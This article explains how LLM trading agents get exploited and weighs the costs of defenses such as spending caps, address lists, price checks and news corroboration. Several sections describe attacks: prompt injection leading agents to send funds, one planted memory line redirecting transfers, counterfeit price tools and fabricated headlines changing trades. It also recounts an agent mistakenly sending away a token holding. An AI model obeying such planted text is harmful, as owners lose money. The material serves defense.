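# Defenses that make a trading agent harder to exploit, and what they cost

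## How a trading agent loses money to others, and how to judge a defense

A trading agent is a program that decides on trades and places them without a person approving each one. Most recent designs run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic designs, many of which divide the work among models acting as analysts, researchers, a manager and a trader. Ordinary investors can now use trading agents too. The US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose. Robinhood's newer built-in agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default, but the customer can switch that off.

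Like any trader, an agent can lose money by being wrong about prices, but it can also lose money because someone has worked out how it behaves and set out to profit from that. Defenses such as spending limits, source checks and private order channels reduce this second kind of loss. Each also adds fees, delays or missed trades, so a defense can be effective and still not be worth using.

### Order books, pools and market impact

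Stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The bid is the highest price a buyer in the book offers, the ask is the lowest price a seller offers, and the spread is the difference between them. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it may never fill. A market order trades immediately, and according to *Types of Orders*, a guide on the US government's site for investors, it guarantees the trade but not the price.

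Traders measure costs in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. One basis point of a $5,000 trade is 50 cents. Suppose a stock has a bid of $99.98 and an ask of $100.02, and an agent sends a market order to buy 50 shares. Only 30 shares are on offer at $100.02, and the other 20 cost $100.06 each. The agent pays $100.036 per share on average, which is 3.6 basis points above the midpoint of $100. Two of those basis points are half the spread, the usual price of trading immediately. The other 1.6 are market impact, the unfavorable price change that an order itself causes.

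Much trading on blockchains uses automated pools instead of an order book. A pool is a program that holds reserves of two assets and sets the price from the ratio between them. A common rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If a pool holds $1,000,000 in dollar-backed tokens and 1,000,000 units of another token, the quoted price is $1. A buyer who pays in $5,000 raises the dollar reserve to $1,005,000. The other reserve must then fall to about 995,025 to keep the product constant, so the buyer receives 4,975 tokens at an average price of $1.005. That is 50 basis points of market impact, before any fee. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would have an impact of 5 basis points. Anyone who sees the trade coming can calculate its impact in advance, and therefore what they would earn by trading ahead of it.

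### Three ways to take an agent's money

One way to exploit an agent is to read or predict its orders. If the agent in the stock example buys 50 shares at ten o'clock every morning, another trader can buy the 30 cheaper shares a minute earlier and offer them again at $100.06. The agent now pays $100.06 for all 50 shares, $1.20 more in total than before, and the other trader keeps the difference. The other trader doesn't need to see the order, because the agent's habit makes it predictable. Some evidence suggests that language models trade in habitual ways. *TraderBench*, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, tested 12 models in simulated crypto markets with increasing degrees of manipulation. The scores of seven models varied by less than one point, which the paper attributes to fixed strategies that do not adapt.

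On a public blockchain, the exploiter often doesn't need to predict anything, because transactions usually wait in the mempool, a publicly visible queue, until someone includes them in a block. This allows a sandwich attack, in which the attacker buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, so that the victim pays a higher price. The victim's slippage tolerance limits the damage by setting the worst price, relative to the quoted one, at which the trade will still go through.

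Another way is to feed the agent false information. In 2000 a fake press release cost the US technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. Someone who plants such a story can profit by betting on the fall beforehand, or by buying cheaply from those who believe it. Wang and Saxena showed the Emulex release to three language models that each held a position in a stock, and all three sold everything, as they also did after a single invented headline. They then simulated a market of 400 agents that decided as the models had. One fake headline crashed the price in every run, because all the sell orders arrived within one decision cycle. Three models are a small sample, and how often planted stories succeed depends on the model and what else it reads, but the experiment does show that an attacker can exploit an agent without breaking into it.

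The remaining way to take an agent's money is to get it to send its funds away or trade at an absurd price. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and outside data as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a message or the output of a software tool, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. An attacker can also tamper with the tools themselves or with the agent's stored memory. The agent may then transfer money to the attacker's account. If it cannot withdraw money, the attacker can have it buy a nearly worthless token that the attacker is selling. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which prompt injection still worked against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. They also checked the released code of seven trading designs and found that two run model-written programs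 directly on the host computer, without isolation.

These losses differ greatly in size and frequency. Trading ahead of an agent takes a few basis points at a time, and the owner may never notice. A false headline can cost a large part of one position within minutes. An attacker who controls the agent's actions can take everything the agent can access. At Robinhood, that is the balance of a separate account opened for the agent.

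### Exploitability and its trade-off with profit

Game theory has a measure for how much a strategy leaves open to others. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. That result is the value of the game, and the strategy that secures it is an equilibrium strategy. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define exploitability as the furthest that an opponent can push a player below that value:

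exploitability(s) = v − min over t of u(s, t)

Here v is the value of the game, s is the player's strategy, t ranges over everything the opponent might do, and u(s, t) is the player's average payoff. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

A small invented game shows how this applies to trading. Treat everyone else in the market as one opponent, who either leaves the news alone or plants a false story. The agent has three ways of dealing with headlines, with payoffs in dollars per headline:

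| Agent's strategy | News left alone | False story planted | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade on every headline at once | +8 | −20 | 21 |
| Trade only on confirmed headlines | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| Never trade on news | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can guarantee itself at most $1, by waiting for confirmation, so the value of the game is 1. Trading at once earns the most when nobody interferes, but it is also by far the easiest strategy to exploit. It earns its extra $3 by relying completely on headlines being true, which also lets anyone who can make a headline false profit at the agent's expense. Never trading on news is not perfectly safe in this sense either, because the agent gives up the $1 it could have guaranteed itself.

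The most exploitable strategy may still be the best one to use. If a share q of headlines is false, trading at once earns 8 − 28q dollars on average and waiting earns 5 − 4q, so trading at once makes more money when q is below 12.5%. Davis (2015), in a thesis on games such as poker, makes the general objection that exploitability leaves out how likely the worst case is and can be a poor guide to results against actual opponents. For a trading agent, however, q depends partly on the agent's own strategy, because one that loses $20 to anyone who plants a false story gives people a reason to plant more.

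For each of seven poker programs, Johanson and colleagues computed a counter-strategy designed to win as much as possible from it. They scored the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who folds every hand loses 750. The counter-strategy to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 from A60 but lost between 305 and 701 to every other opponent. Across all eight opponents (the seven programs and a near-equilibrium player), it lost an average of 142. The near-equilibrium player won only 93 from A60, but it lost to none of the seven programs and won an average of 56.

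An agent can also play a strategy between these extremes. The same researchers solved a modified game in which the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability p and can otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. At p = 0 the solution is the equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is the full counter-strategy. With p set to give an exploitability of about 100, the response to A60 still won 582 from A60, and its average gain of 78 overall was better than that of either extreme. In the two cases they plotted, giving up a little profit against the target removed most of the exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found a less favorable tradeoff in a much smaller poker game. Against one strongly flawed opponent, p = 0.5 kept 46% of the available gain at 6% of the exploitability, and the tradeoff varied considerably between opponents.

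An agent's exploitability also depends on how it combines caution with profit-seeking. Li and Huang tested a simple mixture that plays the safe strategy on some hands and the full counter-strategy on the rest. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, about 14 times the permitted budget, while their method, with the same information about the opponent, stayed at 0.15. Their method calculates the worst case of each complete strategy before playing it and discards any that exceeds the budget. A wrong guess about the opponent can therefore reduce winnings, but it cannot raise the expected loss above that amount.

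A player can sometimes depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, disproving their own earlier conjecture that it was impossible. As Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the method relies on gifts, which are mistakes that lose an opponent money even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total of what the gifts have been worth on average and plays a riskier strategy only when that strategy's exploitability is no larger than the total, so at worst the player loses what the gifts were worth.

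These methods lose their guarantees in markets. Li and Huang's check searches every possible line of play, which is feasible only in small games. Full-scale two-player no-limit poker has about 10^161 decision points, too many to compute the exact equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini measure safety there against the worst case of the player's own starting strategy. A market has no complete list of possible moves. Testers can attack a trading agent and measure how much they take, but this gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a cleverer attacker may take more.

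### The profit account

Since the worst case cannot settle the matter alone, a defense has to justify itself in expected profit:

net profit = edge − ordinary trading costs − losses to exploiters − cost of defenses − running costs

The edge is the expected profit of a trade before trading costs, as a share of the amount traded. Ordinary trading costs are the fees, spread and market impact that the agent would pay even if nobody were targeting it. Losses to exploiters are averages, so a 1% chance of a $1,000 theft on a given day counts as a loss of $10 a day. The cost of defenses includes any fees, plus the money lost to worse prices, delays and good trades that a defense blocks. Running costs cover the model, data and computers. A defense is worth using when it reduces expected losses by more than it costs.

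Consider an agent with $50,000 that makes ten trades a day of $5,000 each. All the figures here are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Item | Per trade | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Edge (15 basis points) | $7.50 | $75 |
| Ordinary trading costs (8 basis points) | −$4.00 | −$40 |
| Running costs | | −$15 |
| Left before exploitation and defenses | | $20 |

The $15 for running costs is probably high for a small investor's agent. The nine data services for which Robinhood lists a price cost $103 a month in total, or about $5 per trading day. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *睡着觉也能炒股*, reports that Robinhood's executives call the model's cost negligible for most trading, though research-heavy strategies could cost more. An agent that reads news all day is closer to those strategies.

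The agent's margin is thin enough that losing four basis points per trade, whether to exploiters or to the cost of defenses, leaves it with nothing. One basis point on every trade comes to $5 a day. Skipping an average trade costs $3.50, the edge minus the trading costs saved, and an agent that skips six of its ten trades runs at a loss. Suppose a defense costs one basis point per trade, or $5 a day, and halves what exploiters take. If they were taking three basis points, the defense saves $7.50 a day and is worth having, but if they were taking one, it saves only $2.50 and the owner would do better without it.

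Even a rare loss can cancel the agent's expected profit if it is large enough. Losing the whole $50,000 would erase the earnings from 2,500 trading days, about ten years, so a one-in-2,500 chance of that loss each day would reduce the expected profit to zero.

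## Limiting what the agent can spend or lose

In the running example, an agent with expected earnings of $20 a day can lose $50,000. The first defense to set up is therefore hard limits, which reduce the worst-case loss whatever information the agent is acting on. These are caps that a broker or separate software enforces outside the language model, so the model cannot override them.

The owner usually bears any remaining loss. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents to US customers, and all five leave the risk of the agent's decisions with the customer. The US fund that protects brokerage customers pays out when a broker fails and assets go missing, but not when an agent makes a bad trade.

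### What different limits stop

An address list contains the only addresses the agent may send funds to. A trading agent rarely needs to pay strangers, so the list can be as short as the owner's reserve wallet and the exchanges the agent uses. An attacker who persuades the agent to transfer its balance anywhere else gets nothing. The list does not prevent bad trades, such as buying the attacker's worthless token through an ordinary exchange. A second list, of the assets the agent may trade, prevents most purchases of this kind.

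Caps per trade and per day limit how much the agent can lose, but they can still allow large losses. Under a cap of $5,000 per trade, an agent that makes ten $5,000 trades in a day at prices 2% worse than they should be loses $100 on each, or $1,000 in total. That is fifty days of expected profit, and the cap never blocks a trade because each one is a normal size. If the ten trades buy worthless tokens, the agent can lose the full $50,000 in a day under the same cap.

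A price check deals with this gap. Before an order goes out, software compares its price with one from an independent source and rejects the order if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the ten bad trades could lose at most $250. The slippage tolerance on a blockchain trade is a weaker check because it only compares the final price with the quote, which may itself be false. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent counterfeit price and news tools that reported Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, a fall of about 60%. The agent treated the fall as a discount and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. A day later the counterfeit tools showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. An independent quote would have exposed the first false price.

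A loss limit stops trading once the account has lost a set amount. With a limit of $300 a day, the example agent would stop and wait for its owner after three trades at prices 2% worse than they should be. This catches frauds that the other checks miss, as long as the loss shows up in the account's value. If an attacker keeps the quoted price of a worthless token high, the account shows no loss until the agent tries to sell.

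The simplest limit is a small trading wallet, kept apart from the owner's reserves. Fireblocks, a company that safeguards crypto assets for businesses, describes the wallet's balance as a hard ceiling on what an agent can spend. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* advises owners to fund only a working budget and top it up on a schedule. If the owner moves $40,000 out of the example agent's reach, a single theft can take at most $10,000. Automatic top-ups weaken this protection because a thief who goes unnoticed can take each top-up too.

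### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A limit that the agent can raise does not protect a deceived agent. Suppose the $5,000 cap is a sentence in the agent's instructions, or a setting that the agent's own login can edit. An attacker who can persuade the agent to send away $50,000 can also persuade it that the owner has just raised the cap, so the cap only adds one step to the attack.

None of the seven released designs that Wang and Saxena audited enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or any other loss limit outside the language model. They had an AI model read each design three times and used a pattern search to check the decisive passages. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. None of the releases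 can place orders, and anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add the limits. Some are risky to run even without such a connection. Two run model-written programs without isolation, and two others load their stored memory in a way that lets a tampered file run code on the owner's computer.

Some brokers supply part of the protection. Robinhood gives the agent a separate account, so it cannot trade with the customer's other savings. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, so a hijacked agent could reveal them. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can now buy options and crypto as well as stocks but cannot transfer crypto, which has the same effect as an empty address list. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* also describes a tool that simulates an order and returns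 warnings before the trade. The agent chooses whether to call it, so the tool helps against honest mistakes but is not a hard limit.

Wang and Saxena point to two regulations that provide a further safeguard. A US rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, and an EU rule requires algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. But a limit that protects a broker may be far above what the owner of a small account can afford to lose.

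For crypto wallets, the company that signs the agent's transactions can enforce the limit. Its software checks each signature request against the owner's rules. The US exchange Coinbase offers such a service. Its *Policy Engine* applies rules about destination and value in order and rejects any request that no rule accepts. A program needs a separate permission to change the rules, which the owner should leave off the agent's login. In a simpler Coinbase wallet for paying online services, only the owner can set spending limits or send funds to other addresses.

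The stablecoin issuer Circle lets customers set caps on an agent's wallet per transaction, day, week and month. By default, the wallet can move 100 USDC, Circle's dollar-backed token, per month. The owner confirms each change to the caps with a code that Circle sends by email. This protects the limits only if the agent can't read that mailbox, and an owner might easily have given it access so it could follow newsletters. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve every change to the rules. *Spend limits*, from the wallet company Cobo, describes limits that stay fixed once the agent's mandate is active.

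Even a limit the agent can't change can have gaps. Blockchain exchanges often require a token approval, a standing permission for another address to withdraw tokens from the wallet later. Circle's list of permitted contracts restricts which contracts the agent calls, but not which addresses it approves. If the list includes the USDC contract, a deceived agent can approve an attacker's address unless the owner has also restricted recipients. Circle's checks also don't cover withdrawals made under existing approvals. The owner therefore needs lists of both permitted contracts and permitted recipients, and should have the agent approve only the amount each trade needs.

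A smart-contract wallet can also enforce the limit on the blockchain. This type of account runs as a program and rejects any transaction that breaks its rules, without relying on a company's servers. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* explains how to give an agent an allowance for each token, such as 100 USDC a day. Some wallets also issue session keys, which are temporary credentials with narrow powers, so a stolen key soon stops working. In an example from ZeroDev's *How Smart Accounts Give Onchain AI Agents Safe Permissions*, the agent can spend up to 50 USDC through one approved contract within 24 hours.

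Two other methods require human approval or a delay before a transaction goes through. A wallet can require several signatures, with the agent holding one key and people holding the others, so the agent can propose a transaction but not complete it. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours. A time delay, such as the one the software group Gnosis Guild offers as an add-on for these wallets, holds each transaction for a set period during which the owner can cancel it. Both methods suit withdrawals and changes to the limits, which are rare and seldom urgent. Using them for every trade would eliminate most of the profit from any strategy that depends on acting quickly.

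### How agents have misdirected funds

In February 2026 a crypto agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead gave away all it held of one token. Its builder, who writes as pashpashpash, had given it a wallet with $50,000. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the builder's account of the incident, traces the mistake to a software crash. Strangers had created a token named after the agent and given it 5% of the supply, and the agent's only record of that gift was in the conversation that crashed. After a restart, the agent read its old messages and resumed tipping people who begged for money. One of them asked for about $320 for a medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them.

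The builder put the loss at about $450,000 and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) put it at $441,000, while Finder gives about $250,000, a figure that comes from the agent itself. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. Selling a lot of a thinly traded token at once brings in much less than its quoted price, so the higher figures probably overstate what the owner could have collected.

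The builder found no sign of an attack, but the case shows which limits would have worked. A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped the mistake if it covered this token. Circle's transfer caps would not have, because they count only its dollar and euro tokens. A list of approved addresses would have blocked the transfer, but also the tips that the agent was supposed to send. The small starting balance did not help, because most of what the agent lost had arrived from outside. A wallet's balance reliably limits losses only if the owner regularly moves any surplus out.

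Attackers can cause similar losses on purpose by planting false memories. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added one line to the stored memory of an agent that handles token transfers, telling it to send all future transfers to the attacker's address. When a user later asked for a legitimate transfer, the agent redirected the money, although nobody had tampered with the request. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes a related attack on ElizaOS, a framework for crypto agents, in which false entries in a shared conversation history carried over to the agent's dealings with other users. An address list stops the redirected transfer in both kinds of attack, as long as the owner keeps the list outside the agent's memory.

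An intruder may also take over the owner's controls. HODL FM mentions an attacker who compromised the dashboard of a trading bot called aixbt and used it to give the bot instructions. If the same dashboard controls the spending limits, the intruder can raise them before instructing the bot. Changes to the limits should therefore require approval from a second device or a second person.

### Reading positions from the broker

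Lobstar Wilde's mistake began with a false belief about what it owned. Yan and colleagues tested how much damage a planted false belief of this kind can do. They replayed a month of US stock prices to agents that each started with $5,000, and altered the holdings the agents saw while keeping the true trading record intact. The altered data always falsely showed one agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, that it owned a certain stock, so it kept selling shares it did not have. The simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, so the agent built up a bet against a rising market. Its $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82, whereas the same type of agent gained 0.9% without tampering.

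A second agent, which chose its own tools and steps, always saw a holding of zero and so kept buying the same stock. It gained 9.8% over the month, more than the 7.8% it earned without tampering, because the stock happened to rise. Neither agent noticed the error, and each repeated it at every decision. This matters more than the exact returns, which mean little because the test covers a single month and leaves out trading fees.

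The agent should therefore get its positions from the broker before each trade, not from its own notes. This alone would not have been enough here, because the researchers tampered with the tool the agent used to read its holdings. So the software that enforces the limits needs its own direct connection to the broker. A position cap based on the actual holdings would have stopped both agents, and a broker that doesn't allow short selling would have stopped the first.

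### Halting or selling: a simulated market

When an agent reaches its loss limit, the limit can either halt trading and keep the position or sell the position, as an ordinary stop-loss order does. Wang and Saxena compared the two in a simulated market where one stock, with a true value of $100, trades for an hour. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, the time that TradingAgents took per decision in their measurements. Other traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. After ten minutes, one of three shocks occurs: a fake headline about an accounting investigation, a large sale by an outside investor, or a crash like that of May 2010, when US stocks plunged and recovered within an hour.

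The researchers then switched on different controls. Their hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost 3% of a full position. A rule-based freeze stops all the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls by three times its normal variation within a minute. Neither control waits for a language model. A third control, corroboration, lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the deepest fall below $100, averaged over 50 runs, with agents that decide as the model DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

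| Setting | Fake headline | Large sale | Crash from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Hard limits only partly contain the headline crash, because the agents sell on the news before any of them has lost 3%. The freeze works better because the first sharp drop triggers it, stopping orders that have not yet arrived. Corroboration removes the effect of the headline completely but does nothing when the agents react to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5%, in 88% of runs. With the freeze and the hard limits added, no run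 crashed.

When the agents sold their positions at a 3% loss instead of halting, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed the price down, which took more agents past their own 3% limits, and their sales pushed it down further. Halting prevents this chain of sales because halted agents don't sell. The freeze did not prevent it, because stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

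This result depends on many agents holding the same stock and using the same rule. One small agent with a stop-loss in a heavily traded stock would not set off such a chain, although it could be caught in one. The 400 agents traded in a fairly thin market and mostly at the same times. When each agent decided at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but in 97% with 600 agents. Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, the freeze and hard limits together kept each fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs that tested it. Its price band follows the average price over the past five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread out enough to lower that average and the band with it.

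If bad news is true, a halted agent is stuck with a falling stock. Wang and Saxena also ran a version that tested this case, in which the stock's true value dropped by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind someone who had held the shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value, so halting saved the owners from selling at the bottom. The result does not show that halting is always best for a single owner, because the comparison is with holding, and an agent that sold before most of the others could still have done better than one that halted.

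### What the limits cost in return

An owner gives up little by barring the agent from sending money to unknown addresses, changing its own limits or working from outdated records, because a profitable strategy doesn't need to do any of these. Setting up the lists of allowed addresses takes some time, and the owner has to add an entry whenever the agent starts using a new exchange. With a price check, the owner gives up only slightly more if the tolerance is 2%. A tolerance of 0.1% would also reject honest trades whenever prices move quickly, which may be when the agent has the most to gain.

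Size caps can be much more expensive, because they affect the best trades most. Suppose nine of the example agent's ten daily trades have an edge of 10 basis points and one has an edge of 60, so the average is still 15. Without the $5,000 cap, the agent would put $15,000 into the best trade. Even if the larger order raised the cost of that trade from 8 basis points to 25, it would earn $52.50 instead of $26. The agent's daily profit would be $46.50 without the cap and $20 with it, so the cap more than halves the profit. But a successful deception is likely to look like an unusually good trade, and an agent without a cap would put the most money into it. If the best trades can wait for a person's approval, the owner can require approval above $5,000 instead of banning larger trades.

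The defenses had a similar drawback in the simulated market. In an hour without any shock, 400 agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash traded 9.8% of their holdings without the freeze and hard limits, but only 4.1% with them. The cap of 300 shares equaled their starting position, so it blocked every purchase that would have taken them above it. With a cap of 600 shares, they again traded 9.8%, and the hard limits protected the market almost as well.

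Freezes also block trades in calm hours, when the agents' own orders can set them off. The DeepSeek agents triggered 0.6 freezes per calm hour, or about six minutes without trading. The Gemini agents, which moved the price more, triggered 2.4, or about 24 minutes. Raising the trigger from three to five times the normal variation lowered the rates to 0.2 and 1.5 freezes per hour. If the example agent lost six minutes of every hour, it would miss about one of its ten daily trades, which would cost $3.50. Losing two minutes per hour would cost a little over $1. A single agent in a large market would rarely set off a freeze with its own orders, but other people's trades could.

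A tight loss limit has the same drawback. If the example agent holds all ten positions at once, it loses $300 in an ordinary market dip of 0.6% and stops for the day. A $1,000 limit would avoid most of these false alarms, but an exploiter could then take $1,000 before the agent stopped.

The cost of a small wallet depends on how much money the strategy needs at one time. If the chance of losing everything in the wallet is one in 2,500 each day, moving $40,000 into reserve reduces the expected loss from $20 a day to $4. That leaves $10,000 in the wallet, enough for only two $5,000 positions at once. If the agent then has to skip four of its ten trades, it gives up $14 a day, and the owner is still $2 a day better off. If it has to skip five, the lost trades cost more than the reserve saves. An address list that blocks most thefts lowers the chance of a total loss at almost no cost, so the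 owner can leave more money in the trading wallet.

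## Checking where news comes from before trading on it

Hard limits reduce the losses from a false belief, but they don't stop the agent from forming one. An agent that reads news therefore needs to check each important story before trading on it. It needs evidence of who issued the claim (provenance) and confirmation from a source that did not get the claim from the first one (corroboration). Wang and Saxena studied 15 published trading designs and found none that combines the two.

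### From headline to decision

Suppose the example agent holds $5,000 of a stock, and a post says that federal investigators have arrested the company's chief executive. Before the agent sells, software outside the language model can check the claim in five steps.

Checking where news comes from starts with identifying the issuer, which is whoever first made the claim, not the site where the agent found it. The publisher's name on an article proves little, because anyone can type it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted invented articles in a news collection that small language models used to forecast events. With a list of 2,000 permitted publishers in place, articles from unknown outlets pushed only 14% of forecasts across the 50% line, about as many as random variation did. When the same articles carried a permitted publisher's name, they pushed 77% across. The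 software therefore has to verify the web domain or a digital signature instead of relying on the publisher's name.

The next step is to look for a primary document. For a US company, this is usually a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, or a statement on the company's website. The software should get the document directly from the SEC or company website, not through a link in the story. A filing proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A missing filing is weak evidence that a story is false, because companies generally have four business days to report major events and some events don't require a filing.

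If no primary document settles whether the news is true, the software looks for a second, independent source. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) uses a simple rule of this kind in a test of trading agents on past US stock prices. The test software groups headlines about the same event into one story, and marks the story as confirmed if an SEC filing, the company's own release or two independent outlets carry it. Such a rule can fail when a company's release is forged. The fake Emulex press release reached the market through a wire service and looked like the company's own, so only a check with the company would have exposed it.

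The software can then compare the claim with market data. This works best when the claim is about the market itself, such as a report that the exchange has halted trading. Market data is weaker evidence about other claims. If the price hasn't moved several minutes after supposedly dramatic news, there is reason to doubt the news. But a falling price doesn't confirm it, because other traders may be reacting to the same hoax, as they did with Emulex.

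Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, propose giving each news item a trust score between 0 and 1 and limiting the resulting trade in proportion, rather than accepting or rejecting the item outright. With a score of 0.2, the example agent could sell only $1,000 of its $5,000 position. If the story were false and selling on it cost 2% of the amount sold, the agent would lose $20 instead of $100. Their test software includes a defense of this kind, but they report no results for it.

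### Why ten reports can be one source

News outlets often copy each other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 were nearly identical to an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and missed many matching articles. In a labeled sample of 150 matches, 52 were copies of the same agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were licensed from another publisher. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

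Some language models treat these copies as confirmation. The researchers invented people and made false claims about them, then asked four models whether each claim was true. Microsoft's phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports under different outlet names. Telling it that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim when given this note, but also rejected every true claim. It had treated the note as a warning, although reprints of a story still provide as much evidence as a single report.

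A more reliable remedy is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Software can find verbatim copies by comparing short sequences of words, but this method caught none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore compare the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two reports:

novelty = items found only in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

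If the later report contains 20 such items and five are new, its novelty is 25%. The researchers treat anything below 40% as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details, so two articles that pass the test may still rest on the same press release.

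The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only the earliest report from each group of copies. Its acceptance of false claims fell from 57% to 9% for verbatim copies and from 67% to 14% for reworded ones. The result for verbatim copies makes the defense look better than it is, because the same detector had originally found those copies. When the rewriter also invented details, the rate fell only to 34%.

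Just counting the remaining sources is much less safe. Suppose a rule accepts a claim once two separate sources report it, and the detector recognizes each copy 92% of the time. If the misses are independent, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 1 − 0.92^10 = 57% chance that at least one passes as a second source, and more copies raise the chance further. On real articles the detector's misses came in clusters, which helped the defender, but the two-source rule still let through 45% of the false claims whose rewrites contained invented details.

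*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a better definition of independence. It traces each source back to its "evidence root", the interview, measurement or dataset that the claim is based on. Six sites that quote the post about the arrested executive share one root. A reporter who called the court and got an answer would add a second.

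Coordinated posts are harder to deal with, because people who agree on a lie can write separate accounts of it. Removing copies only reduced phi4's acceptance of such lies from 62% to 61%. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the outlets, when each one published and whether they repeat the same error, but they did not test these signals. The agent's owner can also require that the second source be one where outsiders cannot post, such as a regulator's database or an established newsroom.

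### How often fabricated news changes a trade

*Fake News, Real Crashes* tests an agent without these checks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It received prices, technical indicators, its current position and a block of news for one of 15 US stocks at a time, and answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena added a planted item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without a planted item. The study covers about 10,000 decisions.

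Fabricated information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, while injected instructions did so in only 14%. Most of the difference comes from the agent's own instructions, which gave it a trading policy. It rarely abandoned that policy to follow injected instructions, but the policy also required it to act on news, so a fake story could change the trade without breaking any rule. Injected instructions still need defenses. This agent had no tools or wallet for an attacker to misuse, but in an agent that can send funds, a rare success may cost far more than a bad trade.

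Invented facts worked best, at 79%. Fake panels of technical indicators reached 65%, false claims that several sources agreed reached 62%, and vague statements about market mood reached 51%. Two short reports of executive misconduct changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. Averages by stock ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because an agent that had no trade planned was usually easier to push into one.

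An invented story still succeeded every time on three stocks after the researchers added up to 240 general market headlines to the feed. They did not test reports that contradicted the fake, which would be a fairer test of a well-informed agent. Without being told to, the agent did check whether a story was about the company it was trading. Fakes that named a different company succeeded only 7% of the time.

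A planted story can change an agent's decision without losing it money. In a two-month replay on six stocks, accounts with $10,000 of their own money and $10,000 borrowed ended $30 to $125 better off on average after a single planted story, because ordinary price movements outweighed one forced trade. Repeated planted bad news cost an average of $309, while repeated planted good news happened to earn $1,309 because the market was rising. These figures don't account for anyone trading against the agent. Each planted good-news story led the agent to place about $16,000 in orders, which someone could have exploited by trading ahead of them.

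### What a text filter can and cannot catch

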